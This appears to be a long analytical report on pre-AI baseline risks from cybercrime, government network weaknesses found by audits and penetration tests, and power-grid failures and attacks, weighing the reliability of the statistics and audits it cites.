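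These figures are for the worst-hit company in a country with more than ten recorded incidents a year, so an individual company's risk is far lower. The estimate of a once-in-ten-years loss also comes from only ten years of data. The rise happened before ChatGPT, though its direction seems more trustworthy than its fourfold size.

Reported losses also understate the damage. Barbosa and colleagues found that a company's fall in market value exceeded its reported direct loss in about 90% of cases. Direct losses in the database came to almost $28 billion over about four years. Outside estimates of the full cost range from 1% to 10% of world economic output, or very roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Even the lowest estimate is more than a hundred times the recorded yearly loss, and nobody knows how much of that gap is hidden damage and how much is exaggeration.

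### What counts as an attempt

The published figures are worst for two inputs the risk formula needs, the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. One compilation that Murray and colleagues consulted gives 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. This matches a count by SonicWall, a firewall company that reports the ransomware its products detect. Murray and colleagues assumed about 3,000 active criminals, which would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal per year.

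American court records suggest a very different scale. Two Russian members of the LockBit ransomware operation each carried out at least 12 successful attacks, one over three years and the other over two, which works out to four to six a year. Prosecutors list only the attacks they can prove, so the real numbers may be higher, but dividing LockBit's roughly 2,500 victims by its 190 affiliates gives a similar figure of about three a year.

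If five successes came from 160,000 attempts, one attempt in 32,000 succeeded. But Murray and colleagues suspect that such counts treat every malicious email, or even every scan for a weak system, as an attempt. In their own ransomware model, they count an attempt only when criminals try to exploit a particular vulnerable device, and they estimate that about one in ten succeeds. Both rates could be right under their own definitions of an attempt. But applying the one-in-ten rate to the 493 million attempts would give an absurd 49 million successful ransomware attacks in a year.

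Other counts vary just as much. Barbosa and colleagues mention that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, records 45 billion "cyber events" a day, a category that can include ordinary logins.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Activity on its systems, harmless or not | 45 billion a day |
| SonicWall | Ransomware detected by its products | 493 million in 2022 |
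| Cloudflare | Attempts to find or exploit Log4Shell | 400 a second in mid-December 2021 |
| FBI | Complaints from ransomware victims | 2,825 in 2023 |
| US court records | Proven successes of one LockBit affiliate | 4 to 6 a year |

At Cloudflare's rate, attackers and researchers together would have made 493 million attempts in about two weeks. Researchers scan the internet to warn the owners of vulnerable systems, and their scans look much like an attacker's. Akamai, another company that protects websites, judged that 57% of the Log4Shell activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources.

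Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and their counts can also rise just because they have sold more products and so detect more attacks. Victims have an incentive to underreport, because a company that admits to a breach can lose customers and face lawsuits. These biases affect different statistics, so they don't cancel out.

Changes in reporting rules make it harder to compare one year with another, whereas a bias that stayed the same every year would have little effect. Since December 2023, for example, most companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a serious attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The record after that date therefore includes some attacks that would have gone unreported in 2022.

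## Audits and test break-ins of government networks

Records of attacks leave out unnoticed break-ins and weaknesses that nobody has used yet. Governments therefore also look for weaknesses directly, and can find them even in networks with no known intrusions. In an audit, inspectors compare an organisation's systems and habits with a standard, for example by checking whether it keeps a list of its computers and installs security updates. In a penetration test, people with permission try to break in.

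In the risk formula, audits and penetration tests help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many people will try. A penetration test measures the chance of success fairly directly for one team and one system, while an audit only shows which defences are missing.

### Test attacks on the American military

In June 1997 the US Defense Department held a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver. An NSA team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that has published declassified documents about it. The exercise led to the organisation that later became US Cyber Command.

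Eligible Receiver's attack on power grids and emergency phone systems in eight cities was a tabletop game, as Security Magazine explains. It is therefore no evidence of how well those systems were protected, though people sometimes cite the exercise as proof that hackers could have blacked out American cities. The team did break into computers at US Pacific Command. According to SC Magazine's summary of a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the team got into the Defense Department's entire network in four days using only commercially available equipment and software. This account is hard to check because so little about the exercise is public.

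Eight months later, real intruders broke into several military networks as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the intrusions, known as Solar Sunrise, confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, including the lack of an effective warning system. Without Solar Sunrise, sceptics could have argued that only the NSA's experts were capable of such a break-in.

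The largest public collection of later results is in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO, Congress's watchdog, read reports of tests on selected weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. It also interviewed officials from nine major programmes chosen for variety rather than at random. In nearly every programme they tested, the testers had found flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

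A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a testing official told GAO that such times mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months on the same task. Some of the flaws were already known. In one programme, only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment had been fixed, which officials blamed on a contractor's error.

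These tests also help check incident records, because testers know exactly when they broke in. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another restarted a system, and its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in the 2023 financial year, according to GAO's online overview *Cybersecurity*, but that total can't include real intrusions that went undetected in the same way.

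The tests may have made the weapons look weaker or stronger than they were. Some programme officials complained that testers received inside information an enemy would not have. The testers and the NSA replied that this information helps make up for the far greater time and money real enemies have. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced methods. The weapons were also unfinished, so engineers may have fixed some flaws before anyone used the weapons.

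Short tests are especially poor evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of getting into a well-defended system in any given week. A one-week test would usually end without a break-in, and the system would look secure. If each week is independent, an attacker who keeps trying for a year has only about a 0.4% chance of failing (0.9⁵²). Real attackers try the easiest methods first, so their weekly chances probably fall over time, but a patient attacker would still do much better than the test suggests.

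### Three decades of American audits

Government-wide audits cover far more networks than test break-ins do, but in less depth. GAO has listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. It widened the category to include critical infrastructure in 2003 and personal data in 2015. The February 2025 High Risk List (GAO 2025) has 38 areas, some of which, such as disaster assistance, are not mainly about computers. Being on the list is a sign of a lasting problem, but it doesn't measure the problem's size, and federal security could have improved a good deal since 1997 and still be on it.

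Counts of neglected recommendations are more specific but easy to misread. Tech Newsday's *60% of cybersecurity recommendations ignored by Federal depts, says GAO* (2023) refers to about 335 recommendations on national strategy and oversight. By May 2024, agencies had carried out 1,043 (65%) of the 1,610 public recommendations GAO had made since 2010 across all four of its cybersecurity topics. Both counts give a minor change to a document the same weight as an urgent repair.

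The Senate's *Federal Cybersecurity: America's Data at Risk* (2019) covered ten years of reports by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of eight agencies. Seven of the eight did not adequately protect personal data, six did not install security updates promptly, and all eight used systems or programs that their makers no longer supported.

Senate investigators returned to the same agencies in 2021 and found that only the Department of Homeland Security had an effective security programme. The Washington Times (2021) reported that large agencies averaged a C− and that at least eight of them got a D. The Senate reports mostly reused the inspectors general's work, so they do not independently confirm it.

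### Ageing federal systems

Old systems, which auditors call legacy systems, can be hard to protect because their makers may have stopped fixing flaws and few people still know how they work. For its reports *Information Technology* (2019) and *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies which of their systems most needed replacing, then ranked the systems they named. The 2025 ranking used 16 attributes, including age, running costs and security risk.

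| | 2019 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems GAO analysed | 65 | 69 |
| Systems GAO judged most in need of replacement | 10 | 11 |
| Age of those systems | 8 to 51 years | 23 to 60 years |
| Systems with a complete modernisation plan | 2 | 3 |
| Systems with no documented plan | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had known security flaws. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing or updating three of the ten systems on the 2019 list. Those three projects were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop.

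Agencies nominated their worst systems and GAO then picked the worst of those, so neither list describes a typical federal system. Most systems on the 2025 list were not in the 2019 review, so the higher ages in 2025 don't show that federal computers in general have got older. GAO also collected 94 examples of successful modernisation for its 2019 report, but these attracted much less attention than the ten problem cases.

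A system's age is only a rough guide to its security. In 2019, the Treasury rated the security risk of a 51-year-old system as moderately low, and none of its hardware was more than four years old. The youngest system on the list, at 8 to 11 years old, had 168 flaws rated high or critical. A list of old systems is therefore better evidence of high costs and a shortage of specialists than of how easily someone could break in.

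### Critical and ageing systems in Britain

The British government had no reliable measurements of its own until after ChatGPT's release. Before April 2023, the Cabinet Office asked departments to grade themselves, and estimated from their answers that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022. It then introduced GovAssure, in which departments assess their most important systems and outside reviewers check the results.

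The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the first year of results. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. Across departments, they found low levels of several basic protections, such as tracking equipment, watching for intruders and planning responses to attacks. The officials in charge told ministers that the risk was extremely high. The audit office concluded that the government was less resilient than it had previously estimated.

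Departments separately reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 (28%) red, meaning serious problems were both likely and damaging. They lacked fully funded plans to fix 120 (53%). GovAssure left legacy systems out because many of its recommended protections would not apply to them. As a result, the government's best data covers newer systems, and it has only brief self-assessments of the legacy systems, which are probably the weakest.

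Staffing was part of the explanation. One in three cybersecurity jobs in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. Some departments had also cut their security programmes to pay for other priorities. The audit office says that under-investment made the October 2023 attack on the British Library, which was still rebuilding its systems a year later, more severe.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed 777 incidents in the year to August 2021 but only 430 in the year to August 2024, even though the audit office by then described the threat as more sophisticated than ever. A change in which incidents the centre chose to manage could explain the fall. GovAssure gives a fairly good picture of the government's weaknesses in 2023 and 2024, but its results aren't comparable with the 2022 figure because that figure is based on departments' self-assessments.

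### Warnings before two real intrusions

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, discovered that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people and the personnel files of 4.2 million government employees. The intruders had logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed in the agency's networks for at least 14 months, according to the Government Accountability Office. American officials suspected China.

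Since 2007, OPM's inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in how the agency managed security. In November 2014 the inspector general found 11 systems running without a valid security authorisation and advised OPM to consider shutting them down. None of the agency's 47 main applications required users to log in with a government identity card, a requirement that would have made stolen passwords much less useful. Auditors had pointed out the kind of weakness that the intruders used, as well as poor security in general.

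The 2014 report came too late to prevent all of the theft, because the intruders had already copied the background-check records that summer. They took the personnel files in December, a month after the report. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that following the advice to shut systems down would have stopped payments to retired employees and the processing of new security clearances.

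The SolarWinds breach is a much weaker example of an ignored warning. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

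Two days after the SolarWinds attack became public, GAO published a report on how 23 civilian agencies managed the risk from their technology suppliers. None had fully adopted all seven basic practices for doing so, and 14 had adopted none of them, though GAO had raised the subject for years. The practices, such as having a strategy and checking suppliers, might have helped agencies find out sooner where they used the SolarWinds program. They probably would not have kept agencies from installing an update from a reputable company, since FireEye, a security company, had installed it too.

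The GAO finding also can't explain why intruders breached some agencies and not others, because all 23 had gaps. When auditors criticise nearly every agency, they will appear to have predicted almost any intrusion. The OPM warning is better evidence that audits can identify real danger, because it named particular systems and a particular missing protection.

### From weakness to risk

Even an accurate audit can't show how often someone will attack a weakness. Suppose testers get into a personnel database and a museum's ticketing system in nine out of ten attempts on each. Foreign spies attack the database ten times a year, while someone attacks the ticketing system once every 20 years. If the attackers are as good as the testers, they will get into the database about nine times a year and the ticketing system about once every 22 years. An auditor could give both systems the same grade, even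 though the database would have 200 times as many break-ins.

If testers already break in nine times out of ten, AI can raise a competent team's success rate only slightly, so most of any added risk would come from less skilled people or from more attempts. GAO's weapon tests fit this pattern, but the testers often had inside information, so an outsider without AI would probably have succeeded less often.

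Agencies and auditors may also disagree about the facts. The weapons officials who questioned the tests had a reasonable point about inside information. But others told GAO that their untested systems were secure, and pointed to a list of protections as evidence. Auditors also make mistakes. In the 2025 review of old systems, GAO revised a recommendation to reflect newer information after one agency disagreed with it.

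Auditors also depend on the records agencies give them. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined whether agencies had protected their data when they gave access to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration project to cut and modernise government. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) reports that agencies withheld records and that two challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had at the six agencies it reviewed, so a lack of findings would not show that the data were protected.

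Comparing audits over time is difficult because the standards change. One recent standard is "zero trust", which means checking every user and device each time they connect, even inside an agency's own network. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 review of 22 civilian agencies, found that almost all had plans for zero trust but only five had followed all the federal guidance it checked. An agency that failed this review may still be safer than it was in 2019, before the government required such plans. Poor results in 2026 therefore do not show that federal networks were equally weak in 2022 or that they have got worse since.

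### Where the recommendations stand in 2026

American agencies eventually follow most of GAO's advice. Edwards (2026), in *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations*, reports that agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, on all subjects, and that Homeland Security had carried out 86%. But new recommendations replace the old ones. Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations in May 2025. It completed five, and GAO dropped two that no longer applied and added seven, so the total in July 2026 was again 39 (GAO, *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). These recommendations cover disaster response and immigration as well as cybersecurity.

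Progress on old systems has been slower. GAO has urged the White House budget office for nearly a decade to make agencies identify the systems that need replacing, and the office had not done so by July 2025. GAO then asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue security directives to civilian agencies but has no power to make them comply. More than three-quarters missed its deadline for protecting their cloud services, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). Outsiders also can't always see what agencies still have to fix, because some recommendations are too sensitive to publish. In January 2026, this was true of 71 of the State Department's 95 open recommendations on computers and security (GAO,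 *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations*, 2026).

In Britain, the National Audit Office gave the Cabinet Office six months from January 2025 to produce a plan for the whole government and start using it. In September 2026, the government was moving from compulsory security controls to what officials call service-led governance, partly because of the critical audit, according to *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026).

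The audit office also wanted a more rigorous approach to legacy systems. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that outdated and insecure systems were still common across the public sector. The government accepted the committee's call for stronger coordination. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government has promised a plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce to modernise legacy systems.

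## Failures of and attacks on power grids and other utilities

Power grids have a long record of failures, most of which did not involve an attacker. Storms, neglected maintenance and faulty controls have cut off power to tens of millions of people at a time, while the largest known cyberattack on a grid before 2023 cut off a few hundred thousand for several hours.

### How a grid fails

A grid can store only a small part of the electricity it carries, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the grid's frequency (normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe) starts to fall. A large drop can damage generators, so they disconnect automatically, which makes the shortage worse. Operators can stop this by cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding.

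Power lines have limits too. Electricity divides among all available paths, so when one line fails, the others immediately take on its share. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may then fail as well.

Operators therefore follow a rule called N−1, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. The grid must always be able to lose its most important generator or line without further failures. After such a loss, operators have up to 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could withstand another.

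In a simple example, a city receives 180 megawatts over three identical lines, each carrying 60 megawatts and able to carry 100. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each, and the city keeps its power. If a second fails before the operators have found another source of power, the last line would have to carry all 180. It disconnects, and the city loses power even though that line was undamaged. In a real grid, the power may then shift onto lines in the next region and overload those. Engineers call such a chain of failures a cascade.

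The N−1 rule works well against unrelated failures. If each of three power plants is down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are down together 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), or about one hour a year. But a single freeze can shut down all three for 48 hours. Most of the danger therefore comes from causes that affect many parts of the grid at once, such as extreme weather, a shared design fault or a coordinated attack.

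### The 2003 blackout in North America

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The weather was warm and calm. The Task Force attributed the blackout to four groups of failures, three of them mainly at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its system, its operators did not notice that conditions were getting worse, and it let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional organisations that should have helped lacked up-to-date information. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. It found no evidence of sabotage, despite a claim of responsibility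 attributed to al-Qaeda.

News reports linked about 11 deaths to the blackout, but that is probably a large undercount. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths than normal in New York City alone, a 28% increase. Lifts and underground trains stopped, pharmacies closed and ambulances took longer to arrive.

The Task Force's main recommendation was to make the industry's voluntary reliability rules compulsory, and Congress did so in 2005. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, an article published five years after the event, reports that companies that break the rules can be fined up to a million dollars a day. It also cites a finding from *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) that there were about 12 blackouts a year affecting more than 50,000 people, with little change between 1984 and 2006. The compulsory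 rules took effect only in 2007, so these data can't show whether the rules worked. The data suggest that two decades of better technology had not made large blackouts rarer.

### Texas in 2021

In February 2021, cold weather stopped many Texas power plants and much of their fuel supply at the same time. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the organisation that sets North American reliability standards (NERC), counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states that shut down, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable in Texas, nearly half the highest winter demand the state had recorded.

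Frozen equipment caused 44% of these problems and fuel shortages caused another 31%, mostly because gas production had collapsed. Power cuts in turn reduced gas production further. FERC (2021) attributes about a fifth of the fall in production to power cuts at gas facilities, some of which may have come from the rolling blackouts that operators had ordered to save the grid.

Early on 15 February the Texas grid came close to total collapse. Its frequency had fallen so far that operators had nine minutes to raise it before about 17,000 megawatts of generation would disconnect automatically. They cut off more customers, which brought the frequency back above the danger level after more than four minutes. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the crisis, some for four days.

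The state's final count was 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia, according to Svitek (2022) in the *Texas Tribune*. The count covers the whole storm and includes road accidents, so some of these people would have died even if the power had stayed on. But BuzzFeed estimated in May 2021, when the official count was 151, that the true toll was four or five times that, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

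Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses from the February 2021 Texas winter storm at $80 billion to $130 billion. The 2003 Northeast blackout affected many more people but cost far less. The length of an outage and the weather during it can matter more than the number of people who lose power.

As with some of the government intrusions in the previous section, these outages came after warnings. Cold weather had endangered grids in the region in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and FERC and NERC had repeatedly told plant owners to prepare for winter. Yet 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants were specified to withstand. FERC estimated that protecting just four types of component from ice could have cut the outages in Texas by 67%.

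Texas's grid also has few connections to the rest of the country, so it could import little more than 1,000 megawatts, while the operator of a neighbouring grid was able to import nearly 13,000 from regions with milder weather. More connections would have helped Texas in 2021, although connections between regions had let the 2003 blackout spread.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, and restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Most customers got power back sooner.

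A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises their findings and describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The panel found a combination of causes: gaps in how operators and power plants controlled voltage, unstable swings in the flow of power, and generators that disconnected in quick succession. Nobody had previously seen a cascade with rising voltage on the continental European grid. The Spanish government's investigation found no sign of a cyberattack.

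The Iberian blackout happened after general-purpose AI became available, but the panel's explanation does not depend on AI. The blackout is therefore reasonable evidence that the fragility seen in 2003 persisted. The panel's recommendations rely on existing technology, as the Task Force's did in 2004.

Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300), compared with the number predicted from death records for 2010 to 2024. It found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 and the interval included zero, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

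*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* found 20 fewer deaths than expected in Spain on the day of the blackout, then 84 and 83 more than expected on the next two days. The net total is 147 extra deaths, again with an interval that includes zero. The two studies' estimates are fairly close, but they are based on largely the same deaths, so the second adds little independent support. Both suggest that official tolls leave out most of the people a blackout kills. Comparing an attack with an accident can therefore mislead if researchers have looked for uncounted deaths after only one of them.

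### A few blackouts do most of the damage

Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, like epidemic deaths and cybercrime losses. Hines and colleagues found strong support in the American data for a power law, in which the share of events larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar results from New Zealand, China and Norway. The most intense epidemics also followed a power law, with an α of about 0.7.

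If α is 1, blackouts at least ten times as large are one-tenth as common, so small and large ones contribute equally to the long-run total. If α is below 1, the largest blackouts contribute the most. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) estimated α for five American utilities, measuring the size of each event by the minutes of power lost per customer. It ranged from 0.71 to 1.44 and was below 1 at three of the five. At 0.71, the largest events dominate the total much as they do for epidemics. At 1.44, events at least ten times as large are one twenty-eighth as common and contribute about a third as much to the total. For western North America as a whole, *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk* found that large blackouts account for more risk than medium-sized ones.

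Average event sizes are nearly useless at the more extreme utilities. Ahmad and Dobson's figures imply that one utility in the north-eastern United States would need 160,000 large events to estimate their average size to within about 10%. It has about 134 a year, so collecting enough data would take 1,200 years. Ahmad and Dobson propose averaging the logarithms of the sizes instead, which requires only 200 events, or a year and a half of data. Their measure is good for checking whether a utility is getting better or worse, but it can't replace the average for estimating expected damage.

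Researchers disagree about why blackouts follow this pattern. An older explanation is that grids drift towards a critical state, in which a small fault can set off a cascade of almost any size. Demand grows until the grid runs close to its limits, a blackout leads to upgrades, and demand catches up again. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart propose a simpler explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020). City sizes also follow a power law, and a blackout is huge when it happens to cut off a huge city. American cities and blackouts have similar values of α. In simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts came from a single break in the network, not a long series of small ones.

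The two explanations have different practical implications. If Nesti and colleagues are right, strengthening the grid makes big blackouts only modestly less common, and money might do more good spent on local generators and batteries. Their model leaves out a great deal, including the repairs and mistakes operators make during a crisis, so it offers a plausible explanation of the pattern but doesn't prove its cause.

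### Physical attacks

In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf electrical substation in California and did about $15 million of damage. The power company rerouted electricity, and almost no customers lost power. Jon Wellinghoff, who headed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission at the time, later called the attack the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the American grid. The FBI said it had no evidence that terrorists were responsible. Nobody has established who the attackers were or whether they wanted to cause a blackout.

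On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a gun attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. The last of them got power back about four days later. The authorities classified the death of an 87-year-old woman who depended on an oxygen machine as a homicide. Two years later, the police had not charged anyone.

Some attackers had very modest aims. On Christmas Day 2022, two men in Washington State cut power to more than 14,000 customers, and they told investigators that they had wanted to burgle a business during the outage. Others planned more ambitious attacks but never carried them out, so the record of completed attacks leaves out some serious attempts. In February 2023, the FBI arrested a neo-Nazi leader and an accomplice who were planning to attack the grid around Baltimore, and courts later sentenced both to long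 prison terms.

### Attacks through computers

The first confirmed cyberattack to cause a blackout took place in Ukraine in December 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that more than 230,000 residents lost power for up to six hours. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, puts the number at nearly 225,000 consumers. Both figures probably count the same customer accounts, in which case more people were affected, since most households have more than one member. Ukrainian staff restored power by switching to manual control.

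A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably intended to cause lasting physical damage and had failed. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

In May 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, a company that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The criminals locked business computers, and there is no evidence that they reached the operational technology. Colonial shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it. The attackers said that they had wanted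 money and had not meant to cause problems for society. The attack would count as an infrastructure disruption but not as an attack on operational technology.

The water incident in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to raise a treatment chemical in the town's water to a dangerous level. An employee had corrected the setting at once, and nobody was hurt. The incident became a standard example of the threat to water supplies. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm an outside intrusion. Databases and speeches that still list Oldsmar as an attack may therefore be wrong.

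The most worrying intrusions discovered did no visible damage. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into American infrastructure networks. In February 2024 US agencies confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations (TSA, 2024). CISA and its partners warned in a fact sheet that the group was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy essential services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. The intruders had been inside some networks for at least five years, so these footholds began well before ChatGPT and belong to the pre-AI baseline.

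### How attacks compare with the weather

| Event | Cause | Who lost power | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Poor maintenance and monitoring | 50 million people | 4 days, then rolling blackouts in Ontario |
| Metcalf, 2013 | Gunfire | Almost nobody | None of note |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | 225,000 customers | 6 hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Cyberattack | Part of the city | About 1 hour |
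| Texas, 2021 | Cold weather | 4.5 million people | 4 days |
| Moore County, 2022 | Gunfire | 45,000 customers | About 4 days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Failures of voltage control | About 55 million people | 16 hours |

Multiplying the number of customers by the hours each one lost power gives a fairer comparison. The 2015 Ukrainian attack caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power, assuming every customer was cut off for the full six hours. The total for Moore County was at most 4.3 million, assuming all 45,000 customers were cut off for 96 hours.

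Ordinary American outages add up to far more than the Moore County attack. The US Energy Information Administration reports that the average customer lost about five and a half hours of power in 2022. With roughly 160 million customers, that comes to nearly 900 million customer-hours, so the attack accounted for less than half a percent of the year's losses. Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, had caused about 3.4 billion customer-hours of outages by the following April, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, or around 800 times the upper limit for Moore County.

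Weather therefore dominates the historical baseline for power cuts, but attacks could still matter. The comparison covers only past attacks, and with heavy-tailed losses, one future attack could cause greater losses than all the earlier ones combined. Unlike storms, attacks can also be timed to coincide with a cold spell or a war. However, the repair crews, spare parts and emergency plans that exist because of storms will also shorten blackouts caused by attacks.

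### Tests, studies and audits

Because large attacks are so rare, governments have also commissioned tests and studies of what one could do. In the 2007 Aurora test, the Idaho National Laboratory physically wrecked a generator using commands sent by computer. This settled an argument about whether a cyberattack could do lasting damage to power equipment, three years before Stuxnet was discovered. But the test was staged on a single machine, so it doesn't indicate how often a real attacker would succeed or how far the damage would spread.

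The National Academies report *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) concluded that a well-planned physical attack could leave a large region without power for weeks or months, and that hundreds or even thousands of people could die if this happened during extreme weather. The committee thought a cyberattack alone was unlikely to cause such a long blackout, though it could make a physical attack worse. The committee finished its work in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security kept the report secret for five years. A later Academies report, *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), concluded that no amount of protection could rule out long blackouts over large areas, and advised the country to prepare to live through them and recover faster.

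In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a FERC analysis that had concluded that losing a small number of important facilities at a time of high demand could black out most of the United States. Some people in the industry questioned its assumptions. Outsiders can't check the analysis because FERC never released it. Cheryl LaFleur, then FERC's acting head, criticised the newspaper for publishing sensitive information that could help an attacker.

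Even if its model was right, the FERC analysis estimated only the consequences of a successful coordinated attack, not its likelihood. The analysis and the Metcalf attack did affect policy. In 2014, FERC ordered the industry to write a physical security standard, which requires owners to identify and protect their most critical facilities.

In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that federal studies had found a cyberattack could cause widespread outages, but that the studies' limitations left the possible size of those outages uncertain. It also found that the Energy Department's plans did not fully meet the requirements for a national strategy. In 2021, GAO reported that the local networks that deliver power to customers were becoming more exposed to attack, and that it was not well understood how large an outage such an attack could cause.

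Water utilities seem worse prepared, although they vary widely in size and funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessment and emergency planning. That figure covers only the systems the agency chose to inspect, and a system without a plan is not necessarily easy to break into. In 2023 the agency had told states to include computer security in their routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry associations sued.

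### Ability or restraint

The small number of serious attacks before AI has two main explanations. One is that attacking a grid is hard, so most people who would like to cause a long blackout can't. The other is that those able to do it, mostly governments, have chosen not to.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose each of 100 hostile groups carries out a crippling attack in any year when it is both able and willing. In one world, every group is able, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing in a given year. In another, every group is willing, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able. Both worlds can expect one attack a century, so their historical records would look the same. A tool that made groups ten times as likely to be able would change nothing in the first world, where they all are already, but would lead to an attack every ten years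 on average in the second. A war that made groups ten times as likely to be willing would raise the rate by the same amount in the first world and change nothing in the second.

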